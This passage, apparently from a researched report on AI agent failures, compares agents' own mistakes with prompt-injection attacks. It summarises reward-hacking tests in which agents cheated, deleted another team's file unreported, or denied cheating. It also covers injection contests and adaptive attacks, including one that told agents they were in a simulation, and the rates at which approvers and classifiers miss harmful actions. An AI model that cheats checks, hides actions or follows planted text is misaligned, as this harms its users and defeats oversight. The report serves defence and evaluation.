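| Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

These users were complaining about their own agents' behaviour, so this collection also leaves out most attacks by design. It probably covers many coding agents and few that pay invoices.

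Cyera, which sells data security software, published the count that comes closest to comparing the two causes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* examined more than 7,200 public records and verified 344 cases of harm to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. It reports that 188 of them involved no outside attacker, but a post by the study's team describes the 188 as the cases that "hit production", meaning that they affected live systems, which an attacker can also damage. The other 156 cases cannot be assumed to be attacks, because Cyera uses the term "agent-inflicted" for all 344, and the 156 may include many without an attacker. The study is good evidence that agents often do damage without an attacker, but it does not establish how often this happens compared with attacks.

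Cyera has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this kind of damage, but it makes a fair point about how security teams look for problems. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* observes that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its list for agents in 2026 assume an attacker. OWASP's list covers some failures without an attacker, including Replit's, but Cyera considers them edge cases in a scheme built around adversaries. A team that bases its tests on such lists will mostly find attacks.

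Surveys can reach companies that never publish their failures, but the survey results cited here don't separate attacks from mistakes. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Kiteworks attributes a figure of 65% to the same organisation, which suggests that the result depends heavily on who responds and how the question is worded. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a January 2026 survey of 418 professionals, which a security vendor commissioned. Among organisations with incidents, 61% had data exposed, 43% suffered disruption and 35% lost money. None reported an incident without material impact, so respondents may have left out the harmless ones. The surveys count organisations, so one with 500 incidents has the same weight as one with a single incident.

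### Why none of these gives a failure rate

None of these collections includes the total number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. If agents made ten million runs in the period covered by Cyera's 188 cases, the rate would be about one in 53,000, but if they made ten billion, it would be about one in 53 million. Nobody has published a total. MCP software is downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month, but downloads do not show how often anyone uses it.

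The number of failures is uncertain too, because somebody has to notice a failure and then choose to publish it. This distorts even a simple comparison between the two causes. Let *M* be the true number of failures from mistakes and *A* the number from attacks, and let *r*ₘ and *r*ₐ be the chance that a failure of each kind reaches a collection. The ratio of mistakes to attacks in the collection is then, on average,

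(*M* / *A*) × (*r*ₘ / *r*ₐ)

Suppose a collection of failures has 60 mistakes and 40 attacks, or 1.5 mistakes per attack. If mistakes are three times as likely as attacks to be discovered, the true ratio is 0.5, so attacks are twice as common as mistakes.

Public reports may overstate the share of failures from either cause. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and its owner has every reason to complain in public, as Crane did, while a thief who copies a price list leaves the original in place and tries not to be noticed. On the other hand, security firms look for attacks and publicise them, and laws in many countries require companies to report thefts of personal data. A company whose agent paid the wrong supplier has no such duty and may prefer to keep quiet.

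Investigators can also mistake one cause for the other. If the invoice agent pays an account ending in 9914, the payment record looks the same whether hidden text supplied the number or the model misread a blurred scan. Only a stored copy of the email as the model received it can show which happened. A company that logs tool calls but not the content the model received may well record a hijacking as a mistake.

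Failure rates for the two causes also need to be calculated from different totals. Any run can contain a mistake, but an indirect injection is possible only in a run that reads an outsider's text. An agent that tidies internal files may have no attacks on its record because nobody outside could reach it, so that record is little use for judging the risk to an agent that regularly opens strangers' invoices. Attackers also look for targets that can make them money, so a low count from years when few agents could make payments is a poor forecast for years when many can.

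Even a reliable count of failures would not be enough to set a budget, because losses vary enormously. At an average cost of $100,000 each, it would take 63,000 mistakes to equal the Binance theft, and most of the user reports above involved little or no loss. The furniture maker should therefore multiply the frequency of each kind of failure by its likely cost. For an agent with a bank credential, rare thefts could easily cost more in total than frequent mistakes.

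### Misconduct without an attacker in the laboratory

Laboratory testers do know the total number of runs. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One part measures reward hacking, which means cheating to pass the check that decides whether a task succeeded. The test involves no attacker. It gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

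| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Similarly, to get on with its task, the agent at PocketOS removed something other people needed.

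The most useful result is how much the models differ. Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company that switches to a cheaper model from the same developer may get a very different agent. Small gaps are less informative. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and in no others would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

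Other tests also found misconduct without an attacker, but at different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its cyber tests 475 times per model and found cheating in 14.1% of runs with GPT-5.4, 12.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% with Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when the testers questioned them afterwards. The institute counts any banned shortcut as cheating and says the label does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

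An agent's set-up can matter as much as its model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

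Some of this carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. The furniture maker's agent keeps notes between runs, so if one run uses a shortcut to clear a difficult invoice and the harness saves a note about it, later runs may do the same.

These percentages come from tasks in which the testers could recognise a shortcut, and the invoice agent may rarely encounter one, so they do not estimate how often an agent will misbehave at work. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) also recounts that several models broke into outside systems from their developers' test environments in the summer of 2026, but those agents were not yet in ordinary use.

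### Which control would have prevented each loss

A company deciding what to fix first can sort the cases by the control that was missing. The last column below is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | Basis of the account | Real loss? | Control most likely to have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Mainly one user, though Replit acknowledged the deletion | Yes, later recovered | No write access to the live database |
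| PocketOS | Founder alone on the task, Railway on the request | Yes, later recovered | A token that could not delete live data |
| Gym booking | ABC News, relayed by a government agency | Yes, to another customer | A permission check on the gym's server |
| Television series | Unnamed sources, denied by the broadcaster | Yes, but probably not through AI | A working backup |
| EchoLeak | Researchers, and Microsoft's fix | No, a demonstration | Strangers' mail kept apart from private files |
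| Vercel | A security vendor | Yes | Narrower access for an outside tool |
| Binance | The company's own investigation | Yes, about $6.3 billion | Unclear without knowing what the tool could do |

Limits enforced outside the model would have helped in three cases without an attacker and two cases with an attacker. The furniture maker can therefore start restricting its payment tool before anyone settles whether attackers or the agent's own mistakes cause more failures.

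PocketOS also shows that such a limit protects data only if it covers every route to the data. Railway had put its delay on the dashboard, which people use, but the agent went straight to the programming interface. Crane argues for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, which would have worked here if Railway had applied it to both routes.

PocketOS did not use narrower tokens, although Railway says they were available. Kiteworks reports that 63% of organisations cannot enforce limits on what their agents use their access for. An auditor should therefore test the agent's actual credentials on a copy of the system rather than assume that a control is in place because the supplier offers it.

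Cyera's larger collection only partly supports putting access first. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent-inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance* reports that Cyera placed 59 incidents under access control, guardrail bypass and privilege escalation. Many others fall into categories such as data destruction or financial loss, which describe the damage but not the control that would have stopped it. For example, a deletion could result from an excessive permission or from an agent with the right permission choosing the wrong file.

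The dispute over causes matters more for testing than for choosing limits, because a test for one kind of failure can miss the other entirely. The PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle rather than planted text, so 300 doctored files might never have revealed the problem. Testers can easily create an obstacle. For example, they could make the payment tool reject a valid payment for order 7731 while another order from the timber merchant, at the same price, is also delivered and unpaid. The agent passes if it reports the error to Ana and fails if it pays the invoice under the other order's number. If the company later adds a tool that runs code, the testers should also leave a fake administrator key in a nearby file and check whether the agent uses it.

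A test with obstacles would in turn have missed EchoLeak, where Copilot was answering an ordinary question and the employee saw nothing go wrong. The invoice agent reads strangers' mail and can move money, so a sensible first day of testing would cover both attacks and obstacles. The testers could spend the morning on doctored invoices, since a successful fraud would cost the most, and the afternoon on obstacles and vague instructions, which the agent will meet every week even if no one attacks it.

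### Reporting that would settle the question

Companies that run agents could answer the question with records many of them already keep. Each would report how many runs it had, how many of those read text from outsiders, and how many could change or send something. For every failure, it would report the task, the access the agent held, the action, the loss, how long the failure went unnoticed, and which check was missing or failed. It would classify the cause only after examining the text the model had received, and would use "unknown" if that text was gone. Harmful calls that a control blocked should also count, because otherwise a company with good limits may seem to have an agent that never fails.

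Finding out which cause is more common does not require a huge number of failures. Suppose 50 companies the size of the furniture maker pooled a year's reports, covering a million runs, and found 40 failures, 30 of them without an attacker. The failure rate would be one in 25,000. The 95% confidence interval for the share without an attacker would run from about 60% to 86%, enough to show that mistakes were the more common cause among such companies. This assumes that the 40 were all the failures or a fair sample of them.

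To find out how many failures a company has missed, two people can search the same runs independently. Suppose Ana finds 12 bad payments, an outside auditor finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The auditor found half of Ana's 12, so the auditor's 10 are probably about half of the total, which would then be

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two searches found 16 frauds, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some frauds are hard for anyone to spot, which is likely when criminals design them to look like normal invoices. A company can reduce that error by starting one search from suppliers' complaints and the bank's ledger, where a well-disguised payment may still stand out.

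Companies have little reason to publish any of this, because the most open company would look the worst, as Anthropic does in METR's list. The two companies that gave METR cases did so anonymously. An insurer, an industry body or a regulator could collect reports on the same terms and publish only the totals. It would also need to check a random sample of runs at each company, because otherwise a company that investigated nothing would report the fewest failures.

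## Can training make hijacking rare enough?

If developers could train a model to ignore every instruction that an outsider plants in an invoice, the furniture maker could let `create_payment` pay any account and worry mainly about the agent's own mistakes. Otherwise, limits outside the model have to prevent the fraud. Developers have made a lot of progress since 2024, but determined attackers still succeed against some of the strongest recent models.

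### Training a model against an attacker

Developers usually start from an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's and both above any text that a tool returns. They reward the model for keeping to this order while somebody tries to make it break the order. People cannot write enough attacks for this, and a model that trains on a small collection learns to resist only those. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained a second model to supply the attacks. One round of the training works as follows:

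1. Software picks a task for the defending model, such as answering an email, and a goal for the attacking model, such as leaking a key.
2. The attacking model may rewrite one tool result or a few unprotected files. It tries drafts on the defender, observes the results and submits its best attack.
3. Software rejects the attack if it changes anything a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task and reads the attack. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
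5. Both models update, so each faces a stronger opponent in the next round.

OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it used for the same stage of training its recent production models. It then trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack that OpenAI replayed from a large 2025 contest. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the contest's scenarios, they succeeded less than 4% of the time on average, and every earlier model OpenAI tested had done worse.

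GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. Its resistance to these ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although flaws in some test cases made a perfect score impossible. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

### What the public contests found

Anyone can try for a prize in a public contest, while companies choose the attackers for their own tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest held that spring on Gray Swan's online platform. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules. Nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The results don't isolate the danger from planted text, because in some scenarios the attacker was the agent's own user, such as someone asking a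 medical assistant for another patient's records.

A later contest did isolate it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan organised with AI companies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 464 people competed for $40,000. Contestants could write text only in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. To succeed in most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give its user a final reply that did not reveal the action.

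The contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Even so, contestants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate against all the models, with no sign that contestants were running out of new ones.

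The variation in attack success rates between models is good evidence that training matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Across all the models, capability had only a weak and statistically insignificant link with resistance. A company therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

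To test whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds an attack that works on the strongest model can therefore expect it to work on many others.

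Attackers in the contest had the advantage of seeing the agent's conversation and knowing exactly which tool call to aim for, but each attack had to work in a single turn. Extended reasoning helped the one model that the researchers tested with and without it, but most of the models ran without it.

### When attackers know the defence

Developers and researchers have also built defences around models, and many of these looked nearly perfect when they were new. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some repeated the user's request or marked outside text as untrusted. Others trained the model to resist attacks, used a second model to filter them out, or put a secret test in the prompt that an injection would disturb.

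Researchers tested 12 defences by having programs search for better wording, training attacking models by trial and error, and running a contest with more than 500 people. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human contestants eventually beat every defence they faced. A company should therefore distrust a near-zero hijacking rate until somebody who understands the defence has tried to beat it.

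That study dates from October 2025 and does not cover the newest training methods. Google DeepMind's experiments from November 2026 do, and they separate the attacker's strength from the defender's. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, a swarm of AI agents shared notes while looking for attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within 150 attempts, the swarm succeeded in 24 of 100 scenarios with the oldest attacking model and in 66 with the newest, Gemini 4 Argon. The defending model was the same, so an attack success rate measured this year may be too low for next year's attackers.

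Criminals may not have access to the best attacking models, or to versions without safeguards. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, each successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3% of scenarios, compared with 13% when Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself.

### Published rates for recent models

The latest rates come from tests with different attackers and different numbers of attempts, so the table does not rank the companies.

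| Model | Attacks | Attempts allowed | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed, from public contests | 1 / 15 | General ones on, injection-specific ones off | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 1 / 15 | The same | 0.4% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The same | 15 | Unknown | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | Adaptive, by GPT-Red | Average over attempts | Off | Below 4% |
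| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive, by a swarm | 150 / 320 | Off | 13% / 34% |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September. Gray Swan ran the test with 1,804 contest attacks that had worked on several other models, and did not revise them against Fable 5.1, so the 1.0% is not comparable with the 34% for Gemini 4 Argon. In Gray Swan's test, most models from other developers failed between 24% and 53% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts.

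Newer versions of two of these models are already in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.6 to the GPT-6 series. The newer versions may resist hijacking better or worse, so a company should look up the rate for the version it runs.

A rate can also rise when the model hasn't changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 failed in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. By September, the figure was 4.8%, and the reported test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

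The setting makes an even bigger difference. In February 2026 results described by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the agent worked by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern at much lower rates. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% on screen-based tasks, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks using ordinary tools. The invoice agent uses ordinary tools, so these results favour it unless someone later asks it to operate the bank's website.

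### How one test finds 90% and another finds nothing

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In March, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GrantBox, a test in which attacks succeeded on average 90.55% of the time against one agent design and 79.05% against another. In November, Shavit reported a pilot in which an agent followed none of the planted instructions.

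| | GrantBox | Shavit's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-v3 | GPT-5.2 |
| Tools | 122 real tools on 10 MCP servers | AgentDojo's simulated tools |
| Attacks | 50 requests, each with a plausible reason for the action | One standard AgentDojo wording |
| Added defences | None | None |
| Runs | 4,000 | 20 |
| Success rate | 90.55% when the agent chose each step as it went, 79.05% when it planned first | 0% |

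Chance cannot explain the gap, but 20 clean runs are weak evidence of safety. Even if the runs were independent, the true hijacking rate could be as high as 14%. They also covered only ten user tasks, with two attacker goals for each.

The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Shavit used a wording that had hijacked an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o in 45.7% of runs. That wording has been public for years, so developers have had time to train against it. GrantBox's attacks were new, and a language model had written each one to suit the available tools. Many were requests for something that looked harmless, such as changing the status of an unfinished task. These attacks had the highest success rates in most set-ups, while requests to destroy data more often made the agent stop and ask for confirmation.

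Differences between models matter too, but they are not the whole explanation, because GPT-5's own results varied widely between tests. It followed GrantBox's attacks in 90.2% of runs when choosing each step as it went. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it took the harmful action in only about 1% to 3% of attempts. The contest's rate includes every failed draft by hundreds of people, many of them beginners, whereas GrantBox used finished attacks. GPT-5.2 is the first model that OpenAI trained on attacks from a forerunner of GPT-Red, so some of its resistance in the pilot may be real progress.

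The scoring method can also change the reported success rate. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for planted instructions, reports that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged them and 15.4% when a rule-based check did. The choice of which attempts to include in the total matters more. In the contest, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, but contestants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. GrantBox's paper does not define success, so its 90% might include runs in which the agent completed only part of the attack.

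Neither result is a good estimate for the furniture maker. GrantBox is closer in one way, because the requests in its attacks look as routine as a request to pay an invoice. Making a plan before acting lowered the rate for three of GrantBox's four models but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-v3. Those models could depart from their plans, whereas CaMeL uses software to enforce the plan.

### Whether injection can be solved in principle

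The strongest argument against relying on training, made by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is that a language model, unlike a database, has no internal boundary between commands and content. Training makes the model more likely to treat a stranger's text as data but does not guarantee it, and an attacker can search for the exceptions. OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025, when it warned that attacks on its browser agent were unlikely to disappear soon (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025).

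The best reply is that companies do not need a guarantee. Ana, the furniture maker's clerk, also reads her manager's instructions and a stranger's email with the same eyes. Fraudsters sometimes fool clerks, but companies still let them make payments because this is rare and the losses are bearable. On this view, a model needs to be only as hard to fool as a careful clerk, and the falling hijacking rates suggest that training could reach that level.

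The comparison with Ana has a weakness. A fraudster who sends her 150 versions of the same trick will make her suspicious, and a trick that works on her may fail on another clerk. But a trick that works on one company's AI agent is likely to work on others that use the same model version, and an attacker can rent access to that model, practise in private and send only the version that works. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red persuaded the real AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive product for resale at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

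A model that never followed planted instructions could still accept planted false information. The invoice agent has to take some facts from suppliers' emails. A false email saying "our bank account has changed" contains no instruction, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still accept it. Similarly, a database that is safe from SQL injection will still store a false account number. Solving prompt injection would therefore not make it safe to let the agent pay any account a stranger names.

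### A tolerable rate for the invoice agent

How rare hijacking has to be depends on what a hijacker can take. Let *B* be the yearly loss the company will accept, *N* the number of attacks it expects in a year, and *L* the average loss from a successful one. The highest tolerable success rate per attack is

*p* = *B* / (*N* × *L*)

Suppose the furniture maker will accept a loss of €1,000 a year and expects 500 doctored invoices. If the agent can pay any account, a fraudster who finds a working attack will reuse it until somebody checks the bank statement, so the company estimates the loss at €50,000. With the payment policy in place, the agent can pay only known suppliers for delivered orders, and the company estimates that sorting out a hijacking would cost €200.

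| | Any account | Payment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per successful attack | €50,000 | €200 |
| Tolerable success rate | 0.004% | 1% |
| Expected yearly loss at a rate of 0.1% | €25,000 | €100 |
| Clean independent trials needed to show the tolerable rate | About 75,000 | About 300 |

Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% would be 25 times what the company could tolerate from the unrestricted agent, but only a tenth of what it could tolerate with the policy. The company might still accept an expected loss of €25,000 from the unrestricted agent in return for the staff time it saves. But that figure holds only if the number of attacks stays at 500. At a rate of 0.1%, each doctored invoice would earn a fraudster €50 on average and cost almost nothing to send, so more fraudsters would send them. The 0.1% rate also comes from fixed attacks, and an attacker who practised on a copy of the model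 would probably succeed more often.

Hijacking would do much less harm with some other agents. A research assistant that reads public web pages, holds no private data and cannot send anything might waste an hour if somebody hijacked it. The best current models may already be resistant enough for that kind of agent, but the published rates don't justify relying on training alone for one that can move money to strangers.

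### What evidence would settle the question

A convincing test would attack the newest models as companies run them, with every safeguard on, and give skilled attackers plenty of time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a step in this direction by Gray Swan, which has repeated its contest several times in 2026 and set up a three-week bounty for attacks on the complete agent products that companies sell. The results would be more useful if the organisers published how many attempts each success took. If the best attackers stopped finding new ways in after the first few thousand attempts, the remaining weaknesses might be few enough to fix. If they kept succeeding at a steady rate, as in the earlier contest, that would suggest many more weaknesses remain.

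The other test is to keep one version of a model unchanged and attack it every few months, over a period of years, with the newest attacking models. Google's results suggest that its failure rate would rise. If a model trained in 2026 still kept the rate below 0.004% against the attackers of 2028, the case for wide payment access would be much stronger. But if each generation of attackers broke the previous generation of defenders, a company would be safe only while its model maker stayed ahead of the attackers, and the furniture maker would need its payment policy for the weeks when the model maker fell behind.

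## Do human approvers and automatic monitors catch harmful actions?

Neither a payment policy nor training stops every harmful payment, so a person or a monitor has to catch the rest before the agent makes them. In experiments from 2026, people who approved an agent's actions one at a time often missed the harmful ones. Monitors missed between 6% and 93% of them, depending heavily on whether anyone had stated what the agent was allowed to do.

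### How often people approve

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

Those rates don't measure whether users catch harmful actions, because most of the commands were harmless. If one command in 1,000 was harmful, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.9%. The 3% of commands that users rejected might have included every harmful one or none. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands, but they can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

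Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something needs correcting.

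But interruptions are weak evidence that users catch harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption can also come too late. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the invoice agent could send a payment before Ana noticed anything.

### Experiments with planted errors

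Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, researchers planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt to see whether the tester would reject it. Testers did so only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after many prompts, probably explains much of that fall, but not why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early in a session. The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and they knew they were in a study. A clerk spending her employer's money might check more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default.

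People did better with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

- One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6% of the seven.
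- In another group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the seven.
- The last group wrote standing rules in advance, and blocked about 40%. Most of their rules (114 of 140) simply told the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times out of three.

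These rates depend on what counts as harm. In the group that decided on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, which few people would mind, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Better displays have so far made checking faster but not clearly more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the display listed every step, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from aquarium passes were wrong. The paper then compares three summaries of the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process.

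The final design listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent than they were with the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

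Confidence was also a poor indicator of success in coding. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

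A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the defects were in programs rather than dangerous actions. Still, older research on automation also found that people monitor a system less closely when it usually works, and the invoice agent will usually be right.

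### What automatic monitors miss

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier, unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Its fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

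In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

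Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from Anthropic's study of testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

Independent tests with vague requests gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced 128 requests for routine software operations, each leaving the target, extent or risk unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same requests to test three products, then rechecked the recorded actions after adding a statement of what the user permitted.

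| Test | Product | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, permission stated | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
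| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

The figures from Ji and colleagues cover the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed. Including another 93 that auto mode exempted from review, the miss rate was 81.0%. The later test used small samples, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code and 84 for Codex.

Much of the failure came from unstated rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, such as a rule against deleting other people's files. Stronger checking models did not consistently help. When the agents themselves received the rules at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These rules came from the benchmark's answer key, however, and a company's own rules will have gaps.

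The furniture maker should therefore tell its monitor that a discount agreed by email replaces the price on the order. A classifier designed like auto mode's would still miss the discount, because it would not receive the supplier's emails.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that guardrails from other developers prevented little harm. The test used 682 coding tasks in which a careless agent could do damage. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approver, and in 14.8% to 18.8% with five systems that judge the text of a request or command. These systems included OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the open model Qwen3Guard, and auto mode with a substitute classifier model.

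Wu and colleagues' own system runs each command in a sandbox and judges its effects. This cut the rate to 6.7%. In a second test, the same command ran either a destructive program or a harmless one. The system wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless cases, compared with 61.8% when its approver could not see the effects. A company cannot try out a real bank transfer in a sandbox, but it can show the monitor how a payment would change the ledger.

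Attack tests need a comparison without the monitor. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, recorded no successful injections in 720 attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The result for OpenAI's Codex is more informative about monitoring. Its automatic reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

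### A hundred false alarms a day

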